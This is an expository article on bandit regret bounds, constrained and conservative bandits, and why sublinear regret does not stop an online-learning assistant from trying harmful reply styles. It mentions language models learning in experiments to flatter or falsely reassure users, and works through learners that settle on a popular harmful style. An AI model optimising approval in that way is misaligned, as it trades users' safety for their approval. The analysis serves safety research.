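# Bandit regret bounds and hard safety constraints in AI systems that learn from their users

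## Bandits, regret and hard constraints

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives its payoff, but never finds out what the other actions would have yielded. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 for clinical trials, where the actions are treatments, and Robbins (1952) gave it its modern form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. Companies now use bandit algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements. The model also fits an AI system that learns online, adjusting to its users' reactions while it is in use. Unlike the gambler's choice of slot machine, some of the actions such a system might try could do serious harm.

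### The model and the meaning of regret

Suppose an assistant can answer in a brief, detailed or playful style. Each style is an *arm*. In each *round*, a user asks something, the assistant picks a style, and the *reward* is 1 if the user approves of the reply and 0 otherwise. The number of rounds, T, is the *horizon*. The assistant observes only the user's reaction to the style it used, not whether the same user would have preferred another. This is *bandit feedback*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts it with the full feedback of an investor who buys one stock in the morning and can look up in the evening how all the others did.

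In the basic version, each arm a has a fixed average reward μ(a), here the share of users who like that style, and each round's reward is drawn independently with the chosen arm's average. Real users differ and their tastes drift, so some models let rewards change over time, and many add a *context*, which is information the learner has before it chooses, such as the user's location or the question's topic. With contexts, the learner aims to find a good policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context. The policy might assign the brief style to a programmer in the middle of a task and the detailed style to a student.

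*Regret* measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. Write μ⋆ for the average reward of the best arm and aₜ for the arm the learner plays in round t. Then

R(T) = T · μ⋆ − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Suppose 70% of users approve of brief replies, 60% of detailed ones and 50% of playful ones. Over 1,000 rounds, the assistant answers briefly 800 times, in detail 150 times and playfully 50 times. Compared with brief replies, the detailed ones lose 150 × 0.1 = 15 expected approvals and the playful ones lose 50 × 0.2 = 10, so the assistant's regret is 25. The assistant cannot calculate this figure because it does not know the true approval rates, but people who analyse the algorithm use regret to measure its performance.

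Researchers try to prove a *regret bound*, a ceiling on R(T) that holds whatever the average rewards are. They usually aim for a *sublinear* bound, one that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. Robbins already had this idea. In his example, a player tosses one of two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. He asked how much the player loses per toss "due to ignorance" of which coin is better. If the player keeps the coin after a head and switches after a tail, the loss can be as high as 17 cents a toss, however long the game lasts. Robbins showed that under other rules the loss per toss approaches zero as the game goes on.

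### Why the learner must explore, and how UCB does it

The obvious strategy of trying every arm once and then sticking with the one that has the best average so far can fail. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a small example with two arms. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. But with probability 1/4, its first trial gives 0. Its recorded average is then 0, so the learner never tries it again and loses an average of 1/4 per round. More data cannot correct the mistake, because all the new data come from the other arm.

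So a learner has to keep returning to arms that look bad. Robbins's solution was to reserve certain tosses for each coin in advance, at ever longer intervals, and to use the coin with the better record the rest of the time. The *upper-confidence-bound* rule (UCB) sets no such timetable and goes by how much data it has on each arm. The version in Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, works like this:

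1. Play every arm once.
2. For each arm, compute the average reward so far.
3. Add a confidence term, √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of those rounds that went to this arm. The sum is the arm's index.
4. Play the arm with the highest index, record the reward, and return to step 2.

The confidence term is an estimate of how far the arm's true average might lie above the observed one. It shrinks when the learner plays the arm and creeps upwards while the learner neglects it. After 100 rounds the assistant's books might look like this:

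| Style | Times used | Approval so far | Confidence term | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| Detailed | 30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Playful | 20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

UCB now picks the playful style, which has the worst record of the three, because it has been tried the least. If the user disapproves, the playful index drops to 1.14 and UCB picks the detailed style next. (An approval rate can't exceed 1, but only the order of the indices matters.) As Slivkins points out, an arm can have a high index because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to play it. The general principle is *optimism*, which means treating an uncertain arm as if it were as good as the data still allow.

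Foster and Rakhlin explain why UCB's optimism leads to low regret. Each arm has an interval that extends one confidence term above and below its observed average, and the argument assumes that every true average lies inside its interval. The best arm's true average is then no higher than its index, which is no higher than the index of the arm UCB chose. The chosen arm can therefore fall short of the best one by at most the width of its own interval. A large loss requires a wide interval, and every play of an arm narrows that arm's interval, so each of the K arms can cause only a limited number of large losses. As a result, the regret stays below a constant times √(KT log T). If T grows a hundredfold, this bound grows a little more than tenfold. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since for every algorithm there is some set of arms on which its regret is of order √(KT). The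 upper bound applies to the sum of the losses, so it limits how often the learner plays bad arms only through that sum.

The main alternative to UCB is *Thompson sampling*, which starts from a prior probability distribution over how good the arms are and updates it after every reward. In each round it picks an arm at random, with each arm's chance equal to the current probability that it is the best.

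### Costs and constraints

So far, the reward has measured only the user's approval, and a user may warmly approve of a reply that encourages them to stop taking a prescribed drug. Constrained bandit models therefore add a second quantity, *cost*, which the learner observes alongside the reward. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), each arm has an unknown reward distribution and an unknown cost distribution, and the expected cost must not exceed a limit τ. For the assistant, the cost of a reply could be 1 if a medical reviewer would judge it dangerous and 0 if not. Somebody has to supply that judgement separately, because a thumbs-up records only the user's approval.

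A *harmful arm* is one that the learner must never play, whatever its reward. Formal models usually define it as an arm whose expected cost is above τ, and regret then compares the learner with the best *permitted* arm. A *hard constraint* requires the learner to play no harmful arm in any round. Because this limits only the arm's expected cost, it still allows some dangerous replies. If τ is 0.1, a style with an expected cost of 0.05 is permitted, even though one in twenty of its replies will be dangerous.

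An *average constraint* applies to a total, a running sum or an expected value, and single rounds may exceed the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues limit the expected cost of the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks its arms, and contrast this with stricter models that limit the cost of the arm it pulls. Suppose a safe style has an expected cost of 0.1, a harmful one has 0.9, and the limit τ is 0.3. A policy that uses the harmful style with probability 0.25 has an expected cost of exactly 0.3, so it meets the average constraint but breaks the hard one in about a quarter of rounds.

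Some average constraints look hard because they apply at every moment, but they limit only a running total. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to experiment with its web page but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Its total reward must therefore always stay above 90% of what the default page would have earned by then. If the default page earns 0.6 a round, each round spent on it adds 0.06 to what Wu and colleagues call the budget. A round with a page that earns nothing removes 0.54, so nine default rounds offset one such round. This is reasonable for revenue, where later gains make up for earlier losses, but much less reasonable for injuries.

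Proofs of hard constraints nearly always hold only "with probability at least 1 − δ", as do many regret bounds. The designer picks the failure probability δ in advance, and it covers all the rounds of a run taken together. With δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that a run contains no violation, and nothing is guaranteed about the remaining 1%. A firm that runs 1,000 copies of the learner should be prepared for as many as ten of them to fail. Making δ much smaller widens the confidence intervals only slightly, because their width depends on δ through a logarithm. In the intervals that Foster and Rakhlin use, with three arms and 10,000 rounds, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 17% to the width. But δ cannot be zero, because the intervals would then be infinitely wide. δ also accounts only for bad luck in the data. If the model is wrong, for instance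 because users' reactions change over time, the stated probability no longer applies.

A learner that must respect a constraint from the first round needs a *safe start*, which is an arm or set of arms that the designers know to be safe before learning begins. Zonlex uses its default page, and Pacchiano and colleagues assume one safe action with a known cost c₀. The *slack* is the distance between that cost and the limit, τ − c₀, and it limits how often a learner can mix an untested arm into its choices. Their regret bound is of order √(KT)/(τ − c₀), so halving the slack doubles the bound.

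### What the learner knows about the harmful arms

The difficulty of respecting a hard constraint depends mostly on what the developers know about the harmful arms beforehand. In the easiest case, they know which arms are harmful. For example, if they know that a style that imitates a doctor's orders is dangerous, they can remove it and run UCB on the remaining styles. The constraint then holds with certainty, with no failure probability δ, and the regret bound holds for the arms that remain. The developers could also remove a style for medical questions only. Slivkins describes "sleeping" bandits, in which arms are unavailable in some rounds, and versions of UCB work well there too.

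The problem is harder when nobody knows which arms are harmful, but the learner can still draw conclusions about untried arms if they resemble ones already tried. Suppose the assistant's styles lie on a dial of bluntness from 0 to 1, and the expected costs of two styles never differ by more than the distance between them on the dial. (This is a Lipschitz condition.) If the setting 0.4 has an expected cost of at most 0.1 and the limit is 0.3, the assistant can know that every setting from 0.4 to 0.6 is safe before trying it. Data from those settings may then let it go further. A Lipschitz condition supports conclusions only about nearby arms, while a linear relation between an arm's features and its cost also supports conclusions about distant ones. In both cases, the conclusion that an untried arm is safe depends on the assumption. Slivkins warns that regret bounds of this kind can be too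 optimistic when a strong assumption does not quite hold. With a hard constraint, the same error can lead the learner to treat a harmful arm as safe.

That leaves harmful arms that nobody has identified and that resemble nothing the learner has tried. The basic bandit model treats all arms as unrelated, so the reward of one gives no information about the others. If costs behave the same way, the learner can find out that an arm is harmful only by playing it, and that first play already violates a hard constraint. If the learner always stays with the safe start, it learns nothing about the other arms, and its regret grows in proportion to T if one of them is both permitted and better.

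A sublinear regret bound is not enough to justify letting an assistant go on learning from its users after release if some of the replies it might try are ones it must never give. The bound guarantees that in the long run the assistant will do almost as well, on average, as if it had known the best style from the beginning. But regret is a sum over rounds, and it can stay small even when a few of its terms are unacceptable. The developer therefore has to prove or arrange something else: a constraint on every single action, a safe start with enough slack, some known similarity between arms, or a person the assistant can ask before it tries something new.

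## What an ordinary regret bound implies for harmful arms

An ordinary bandit learner has to try a harmful arm now and then to keep its regret low. It must do well both with users who dislike a style and with users who like it best, and it can learn which users it has only by trying the style. An assistant that never tried the playful style would have no regret among users who preferred brief replies, but its regret would grow in proportion to T among users who preferred playful ones.

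### The lower bound of Lai and Robbins

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how often a good learner has to try a worse arm. They considered learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, however small, on every problem of a given kind, such as every problem with yes-or-no rewards. As T grows, such a learner must play a worse arm, on average, at least about

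ln T / KL(worse arm, best arm)

times. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For two arms whose users approve with probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose users approve of a careful style 60% of the time and of a harmful style 40% of the time. The learner doesn't know these rates and has to determine whether the harmful style is as popular as the careful one. Each disapproval of the harmful style is 1.5 times as likely if its true approval rate is 0.4 as if it is 0.6, and each approval is 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 0.6. On a logarithmic scale, each reaction therefore shifts the evidence by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 in one direction or the other. Since 60% of the reactions are disapprovals, the evidence against the harmful style grows on average by 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 ≈ 0.081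 per play, which is the divergence KL(0.4, 0.6). With a million users, ln T is about 13.8, and the evidence reaches that level after about 13.8/0.081 ≈ 170 plays. The odds are then about a million to one against the harmful style being as popular as the careful one.

The proof shows why the odds have to be as long as T to one. Imagine a rival world identical to the real one except that the harmful style's approval rate is slightly above 0.6. There, this style is the best arm, and a good learner plays it nearly all the time. Suppose that in the real world the learner gives the style up after 50 plays, however long the run. It has collected about 50 × 0.081 ≈ 4 units of evidence, so the same 50 reactions are only about 60 times less likely in the rival world. In the rival world, the learner therefore has roughly a one in 60 chance of abandoning the best arm for good, and its expected regret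 grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, it must cut that chance to about one in T, which takes about ln T units of evidence.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive the result in a few lines from a single inequality. For each arm, they multiply the expected number of plays by the divergence between the arm's reward distributions in the two worlds, and sum the products. The sum must be large enough to account for how differently the learner behaves in the two worlds. A learner that plays an arm rarely in one world and almost always in the other must therefore have tested the arm enough to tell the worlds apart.

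### From plays to injuries

Suppose the harmful style injures one in every 1,000 users who receive it, perhaps by persuading them to stop a treatment they need. Nobody knows this, and the learner's only feedback is approvals. The 170 plays lose 170 × 0.2 = 34 expected approvals out of about 600,000, which is excellent by the standard of regret. The chance that they injure at least one person is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰ ≈ 16%. This risk keeps growing as long as the system runs, since every tenfold increase in T adds about 28 plays.

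The lower bound describes the best that a consistently good learner can do in the long run. Auer and colleagues also proved an upper bound for UCB, which plays a worse arm at most about 8 ln T/Δ² + 4 times on average, where Δ is the difference between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. With Δ = 0.2 and a million users, the upper bound is about 2,770 plays. UCB's actual number of plays should fall between the two bounds. It mostly stops playing the harmful style once the confidence term, √(2 ln t/n), has shrunk to about Δ, which takes roughly 690 plays of that style. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a more refined algorithm, KL-UCB, that does better. Its regret can be brought arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins rate for yes-or-no rewards.

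The figure of 170 is not a strict minimum, because the theorem concerns the limit of very large T. Balsubramani (2026) compared this limit with the regret of algorithms on real data in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*. The arms were ten popular films, and the reward was 1 if a viewer had rated the film at least four stars. After 20,000 rounds, UCB had about four times the regret given by the Lai–Robbins formula, while the algorithms that match the formula in the limit had only 53% to 81% of the regret it gives. If the same ratios held for the assistant, a refined algorithm might play the harmful style only 90 times, which would still carry a 9% chance of an injury.

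Several features of a real deployment push the count up:

| One million users, injury rate 1 in 1,000 | Plays of the harmful style | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, approval 0.4 against 0.6 | 170 | 16% |
| UCB, rough estimate for the same rates | 690 | 50% |
| UCB, proved ceiling for the same rates | 2,770 | 94% |
| Lower bound, approval 0.55 against 0.6 | 2,680 | 93% |
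| Lower bound, 0.4 against 0.6, in 50 topics learned separately | 6,100 | 99.8% |

If 55% of users approve of the harmful style instead of 40%, the learner needs about 16 times as many plays to establish that it is worse, even though the style is just as dangerous. How much the learner explores an arm depends on the arm's popularity, not on how much harm it does.

In the last row, the learner treats each context as a separate problem. With 50 topics and 20,000 users per topic, the bound gives about 122 plays per topic, or 6,100 in all. Sharing data between topics would reduce this, provided that users' tastes are similar across them. Finer divisions are worse still, because a learner with very little data can hardly favour any arm. Garivier and colleagues prove this for every learner that, on every problem, plays the best arm at least as often as random choice would. If an assistant chooses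 between two styles with approval rates of 0.55 and 0.6, and learns each user's taste from scratch over 24 messages, it must use the harmful style for at least six of them on average. Over a million messages, that makes at least 250,000 harmful replies and about 250 injuries.

All these counts are averages over many possible runs, and single runs can be much worse. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, showed that algorithms tuned to the Lai–Robbins bound necessarily have a regret distribution with the very heavy tail of a truncated Cauchy distribution, so regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. In a high-regret run, the best arm does badly at first through bad luck, and the learner spends a long time on a worse one. They also found that UCB can be made more robust if it explores more. When an arm is harmful, this extra exploration makes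 a disastrous run less likely but adds plays of the harmful arm to ordinary runs.

### When users prefer the harmful arm

So far the harmful style has been less popular, so the learner has tended to abandon it. The approval rates could also be reversed, with 60% of users approving of the harmful style and 40% of the careful one. This is plausible because flattery and false reassurance are pleasant to receive, and some language models have learned to please users in harmful ways in laboratory experiments.

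The Lai–Robbins calculation is the same as before, except that the careful style is now the "worse" arm. The learner plays it about 170 times and uses the harmful style for the other 999,830 users, injuring about 1,000 of them. The upper bound for UCB now limits the careful style to an average of about 2,770 plays, so it guarantees that, on average, at least 997,000 users receive the harmful one. A better learning algorithm would settle on the harmful style sooner.

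Redefining regret to compare the learner with the best *permitted* arm does not help by itself. In this example, the learner gains 0.2 expected approvals over that arm each time it uses the harmful style, so its regret is about minus 200,000. An upper bound on regret cannot rule out behaviour that makes regret negative. The developers also cannot count on injured users' disapproval to correct the learner, because even if every injured user disapproved, the harmful style's approval rate would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5994.

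### Giving harm a large negative reward

The obvious fix, if the system can detect injuries, is to subtract a penalty H from the reward for each one. With H = 1,000, the harmful style's average reward drops from 0.6 to about 0.6 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.4, below the careful style's 0.4. The careful style is now the best arm, and a learner with low regret will eventually settle on it. With H below 200, the harmful style would still have the higher average reward, so the developers need a fair idea of how common the injury is before they choose H.

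The penalty also weakens the guarantee. The bound of Auer and colleagues assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they now lie between −1,000 and 1. The developers can divide them by 1,001 to restore a range of length one, but this shrinks the gap between the arms from 0.8 to 0.0008. The bound of 8 ln T/Δ² on plays of the harmful style then rises to about 173 million, in a run with one million users. A larger H doesn't help much. The range grows along with the gap, so the rescaled gap can never exceed the injury rate of 0.001, and the bound never falls below 110 million. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020) shows that a learner doesn't need to know the range of rewards in advance, but the length of that range still multiplies its regret.

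The problem affects the algorithm's behavior as well as the proof. If UCB uses confidence terms wide enough for rewards between −1,000 and 1, it can barely distinguish the two styles after a million rounds. A rough calculation from its index gives about 450,000 plays of the harmful style and 450 injuries, compared with 1,000 injuries without a penalty. But in the original example, where users disliked the harmful style, the same penalty raises harmful plays from about 690 to about 420,000, because possible penalties make every arm more uncertain and UCB responds to uncertainty by exploring.

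A better algorithm can reduce the damage, for instance by accounting for the variance of the rewards, but cannot eliminate it. Garivier and colleagues' lower bound covers any reward distribution. It depends on the smallest divergence between an arm's actual reward distribution and any distribution that would make that arm the best. When users prefer the harmful style, the nearest such alternative is a style that injures about one user in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000. The divergence is only about 0.0008, so a consistently good learner needs, in the long run, about 17,000 plays and 17 injuries to rule out that alternative.

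The learner gets no information from the penalty until somebody is hurt. Until then, the harmful style's record contains no −H, however large H may be, and looks just like that of a harmless style with the same approval rate. On average, 1,000 users receive the style before the first injury. If the developers left UCB's confidence terms at their usual width, the learner would usually drop the style after that injury, but the proof would no longer apply and one person would already have been hurt.

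Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, offer a more careful form of the penalty. As in other constrained models, their learner observes a cost separately from the reward. Here the cost is a risk score between 0 and 1, with a limit on its average. Each round adds either the lost reward or the excess risk to the regret, whichever is greater, so popularity can no longer make up for harm. The algorithm is optimistic about both reward and risk. It plays the arm whose reward might be highest among those that might still be safe. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of times it plays unsafe arms grows only like log T, and that no algorithm of this kind can do essentially better for large T.

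For the popular harmful style and a limit of one injury per 10,000 users, the leading term of their bound is about 9,800 plays and ten injuries, a hundredth of the harm that plain UCB would do. But those ten injuries are the evidence the learner acts on. If both the injury rate and the limit were ten times lower, the learner would need about ten times as many plays, and the expected number of injuries would still be about ten. Chen and colleagues accept such harm on purpose. They have drug trials in mind, where somewhat more nausea in a few patients may be worth risking to find a good dose, but risking deaths would be hard to justify in the same way.

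Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, explain that ordinary exploration is acceptable in bandit theory because the theory assumes bounded rewards. If every action has a bounded expected loss, good performance later can make up for any mistake. If rewards can be arbitrarily bad, a single exploratory action can have infinite expected regret. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem has one action with unlimited positive reward and another with unlimited negative reward, and a learner without further information can only guess which is which. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object for the same reason to most learning algorithms with regret guarantees, which in effect try every possible behaviour and see what works.

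### Where the bound is a good reason to explore

Regret bounds still suit the applications for which companies mostly use them. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi mention choosing advertisements, designing web pages and routing data through a network. A bad choice in these applications loses a click or adds a few milliseconds of delay, and the next choice can make up for it. Suppose the careful and harmful styles were instead two harmless page layouts with approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4. A company that settled on the worse layout without exploring would lose 200,000 approvals over a million visitors, while UCB would lose at most about 550 on average.

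The argument can hold even when the stakes are high. Lai and Robbins call clinical trials "a more worthy setting" for the problem than slot machines. Suppose a million patients need one of two treatments, which cure 60% and 40% of them, and no doctor knows which is which. An even split would give 500,000 patients the worse treatment, whereas UCB would give it to fewer than 2,800 on average. Low regret protects patients here because every patient has to receive something and either treatment might be the worse one. An assistant is rarely in this position, because it can usually give a reply that its developers already know to be safe, and its users gain little if it learns whether a more dangerous style would please them more.

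The bound also still holds if the developers know which arms are harmful and delete them before running UCB. Under the lower bound, the learner no longer has to play a deleted arm, because it only had to test that arm in case it was the best choice, and now it can't choose it. In the example where users prefer the harmful style, deletion loses about 200,000 approvals over a million rounds, but none of these count as regret against the best permitted arm. As Liaw and Plaut note, knowing the exact safety constraint in advance solves the Heaven or Hell problem immediately, but in practice developers may not know it.

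## Proofs for constraints that hold on average

Developers who don't know which arms are harmful cannot delete them, but they can build a limit on harm into the learning problem. Most constrained bandit models limit a total or an average, and researchers have proved that a learner can respect such a limit and have sublinear regret. Depending on the model, a learner that meets its guarantee may play a harmful arm three times in a million rounds or nearly a million times.

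### A floor under the running total

The conservative bandit of Wu and colleagues, the model behind the Zonlex example, has a default arm with a known average reward μ₀ and an allowance α. The expected rewards of the arms played so far must always add up to at least a share 1 − α of what the default arm would have earned:

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every round t

The budget is the left side minus the right side. If the default arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the allowance is 10%, each default round adds 0.05 to the budget, and nine default rounds offset one round with an arm that gives no reward.

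A simple algorithm called BudgetFirst plays the default arm until the budget covers the largest regret that UCB could have over the whole run, and then runs UCB without further checks. If that regret is 2,000, building the budget takes 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 rounds. If the best arm yields 0.1 more reward per round than the default, those rounds alone add 4,000 to the regret. In the worst case, BudgetFirst multiplies UCB's regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

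Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, *Conservative UCB*, spends its budget as it earns it. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on every arm's average reward.
2. Find the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the arm UCB would play.
3. Calculate what the budget would be after playing that arm if every arm were only as good as its lower bound.
4. Play the arm if the result is zero or more. Otherwise play the default arm.

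The algorithm is therefore optimistic when it picks a candidate arm and pessimistic when it checks whether playing that arm could break the constraint. In the example, an untried arm has a lower bound of zero, so the learner plays the default arm nine times and explores in the tenth round. It repeats this pattern until it has enough data to raise some arm's lower bound above zero. Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with a default arm at 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With the simplest of their confidence intervals and δ = 1/10,000, a rough calculation suggests that the learner would repeat the pattern for about 3,600 rounds.

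The constraint adds a separate term of order KL/(αμ₀) to UCB's usual regret bound of order √(KTL), where L is a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must incur regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) on some problems, even if it has to satisfy the constraint only in the last round.

Later work reduced the regret added by the constraint and strengthened the guarantee. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) added contexts and proved that this extra regret does not grow with T. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) removed the failure probability δ. Its algorithm counts the rewards it has actually received and leaves the default arm only if the constraint would still hold with a next reward of zero. Since no reward can be below zero, the constraint holds with certainty.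 However, this guarantee covers only the running total, and the learner still tries arms it knows nothing about.

None of these constraints includes a term for harm. In the example where 60% of users approve of the harmful style and 40% approve of the careful one, if the careful style is the default and the allowance is 10%, the learner needs 0.36 approvals per round. On average, each use of the careful style adds 0.04 to the budget and each use of the harmful style adds 0.24. Conservative UCB will therefore settle on the harmful style, and the more it uses that style, the further it gets from violating its constraint.

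If users dislike the harmful style, the constraint mainly spreads plays of that style out over time. Wu and colleagues show that, when the confidence intervals hold, a worse arm is played at most 4L/Δ² + 1 times, the same kind of limit as in ordinary UCB. The Lai–Robbins lower bound still applies to any learner that does well on every problem.

Some AI systems learn from comparisons instead of ratings. They show a user two replies and record which one the user prefers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, extended the running-total constraint to this kind of feedback, which developers also use to fine-tune language models. A comparison reveals only the difference between two replies, not how good either one is in absolute terms, so Deb and colleagues score each reply by its probability of beating the best one available. They count only the better of the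 two replies shown. When the budget runs low, their algorithm pairs the trusted baseline reply with a promising one that it is still uncertain about.

In one of their simulations, with a floor at 95% of the baseline's score, an ordinary learner dropped to 84% and stayed below the floor for about 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but had 1.39 times the regret. Because only the better reply in each pair counts, a harmful reply doesn't lower the score when it appears beside a good one, so even the cautious fallback can show users a harmful reply. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version in which every displayed pair must meet the baseline's standard, but it would still allow such replies if it kept the same scoring.

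### Losing almost nothing to the baseline

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that conservative constraints permit losses that grow in proportion to αT. With a 10% allowance and a default arm that gives a reward of 0.5 per round, a learner can lose 50,000 against that arm over a million rounds. A developer might prefer a learner whose total loss against the baseline stays below a constant, however long it runs.

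Lattimore proved in 2015, in a theorem restated in *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), that under bandit feedback a learner with constant regret against one fixed baseline arm cannot have sublinear regret against all the others. Such a learner can hardly ever try another arm, so it cannot find out when one has become better.

Müller and colleagues get around the theorem by using a *mixture* as the baseline, meaning a random choice that picks each arm with probability at least p. At first their learner almost always follows the mixture and gives a tiny weight to an ordinary learning algorithm. When the data show that the mixture is doing badly, the learner doubles that weight and starts a new phase. By then it has beaten the mixture by enough to cover what it might lose in the next phase. Its total expected loss against the mixture is at most 1, and its regret against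 the best arm is of order √T/p, up to logarithmic factors.

In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) reduced this regret to order √(T/p), which matches a lower bound of Müller and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. They also allowed for delayed feedback, as when a patient's outcome becomes known only weeks after treatment. Delay is dangerous because the learner may repeat a bad choice many times before the first bad result arrives. Let D be the sum of the delays in a run. Hu and colleagues prove that any learner whose loss against the baseline never exceeds log D must have regret of at least order √(D/p) on some problems.

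The baseline is "safe" only in that its average reward is acceptable. It gives every arm a probability of at least p, so it plays the harmful arms too. Hu and colleagues set p to 0.001 in their experiments. A learner that followed such a baseline for a million rounds would play each harmful arm at least 1,000 times on average, and √(T/p) would be about 32,000. Lowering p to one in a million could reduce the harmful plays to one per arm, but √(T/p) would then be a million, as large as the number of rounds, and the regret bound would guarantee nothing. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected loss against a baseline to a logarithmic amount, but its learner also relies on a baseline that covers the arms.

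### A budget for total harm

In a *bandit with knapsacks*, which Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced in 2013, harm can be measured separately from reward. Every play brings a reward and uses up part of a limited resource, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can before the resource runs out. The resource can be money or a permitted number of injuries.

A two-arm example from Chen and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. One arm has an average reward of 1/2 and never does harm. The other has a reward of 1 and does harm every time. If the limit is 1% over a run of a million rounds, the budget allows 10,000 harms. The best plan is then to play the harmful arm 10,000 times and the harmless one for the other 990,000 rounds, for a total reward of 505,000.

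Regret in this model compares the learner with that plan. A learner that never plays the harmful arm earns 500,000 and has a regret of 5,000. Its regret grows in proportion to T, so a run ten times as long would give a regret of 50,000. Each harmful play reduces the regret by 0.5, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 must have played the harmful arm at least 8,000 times. A low regret bound in this model therefore guarantees a minimum amount of harm as long as the harmful arm gives more reward.

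The budget also doesn't restrict timing, so the learner could use all of it in the first 10,000 rounds. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) rules this out by requiring the average cost so far to stay within the limit in every round. Its algorithm skips a round if a play might break the constraint. It also plans for an average cost slightly below the limit, which builds up a reserve and makes skipping less common. The algorithm's regret is of order K log T, the same growth that earlier algorithms achieved under the looser constraint on the final total.

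In the two-arm example, the learner must now play the harmless arm 99 times before it can play the harmful arm once. This helps if early harm would be especially bad, for instance because a clinic could stop the trial after the first few cases. But over a million rounds, the constraint still permits 10,000 harmful plays. Elumar and colleagues show that the best plan in their benchmark never needs more than two arms, and when it uses two, one has an average cost above the limit and the other below it.

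Elumar and colleagues suggest clinical trials as an application, with side effects as the cost. Chen and colleagues also consider clinical trials, but they reject constraints that hold on average for this use. A trial that alternates between useless placebos and effective but harmful doses may have an acceptable average level of harm, but that average does not protect the patients who receive the harmful doses.

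### A limit on the expected cost of a random choice

Pacchiano and colleagues apply their limit on the expected cost of a mixture afresh in every round, so the learner cannot save up permission to do harm. Their algorithm is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost:

1. For every arm, compute an upper confidence bound on its reward and another on its cost.
2. Find all the mixtures whose expected cost stays within τ even if every arm is as costly as its upper bound. The safe start alone always qualifies.
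3. Among these, choose the mixture with the highest reward according to the upper bounds.
4. Draw an arm at random from the mixture, play it, and record its reward and cost.

Pessimism complicates the regret proof because it can exclude the best mixture at first. Pacchiano and colleagues compensate by widening the confidence terms for reward, but not those for cost, by a factor of 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), where τ is the cost limit and c₀ is the cost of the safe start. If the safe start has a cost of 0.1 and the limit is 0.3, this factor is 11. An untested arm then looks so promising that the learner tries it as often as the cost limit allows. The same factor makes the regret bound grow as the slack τ − c₀ shrinks. The bound is of order d√T/(τ − c₀) when d features describe each arm. Some dependence on the slack is unavoidable, since the regret of any algorithm must be at least of order 1/(τ − c₀)²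 on some problems, or of order 10,000 when the slack is 0.01.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture meets the limit in every round, but the arm the learner draws from it may still be harmful. Even if the learner treats an untested arm as always harmful, it can give that arm a 22% probability in the example above, because 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 1 ≈ 0.3. It can do this from the first round, before it has any evidence about the arm.

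More data does not necessarily stop the harmful plays. If a harmful arm has a higher expected reward than the best permitted arm, and the permitted arm is strictly below the limit, adding a little of the harmful arm to the mixture raises the reward without breaking the limit. The best permitted mixture therefore always includes some of the harmful arm. In the two-arm example with a limit of 1%, the best mixture plays the harmful arm with a probability of exactly 1%. Over a million rounds this is again about 10,000 harmful plays, and a learner with low regret has to approach that number.

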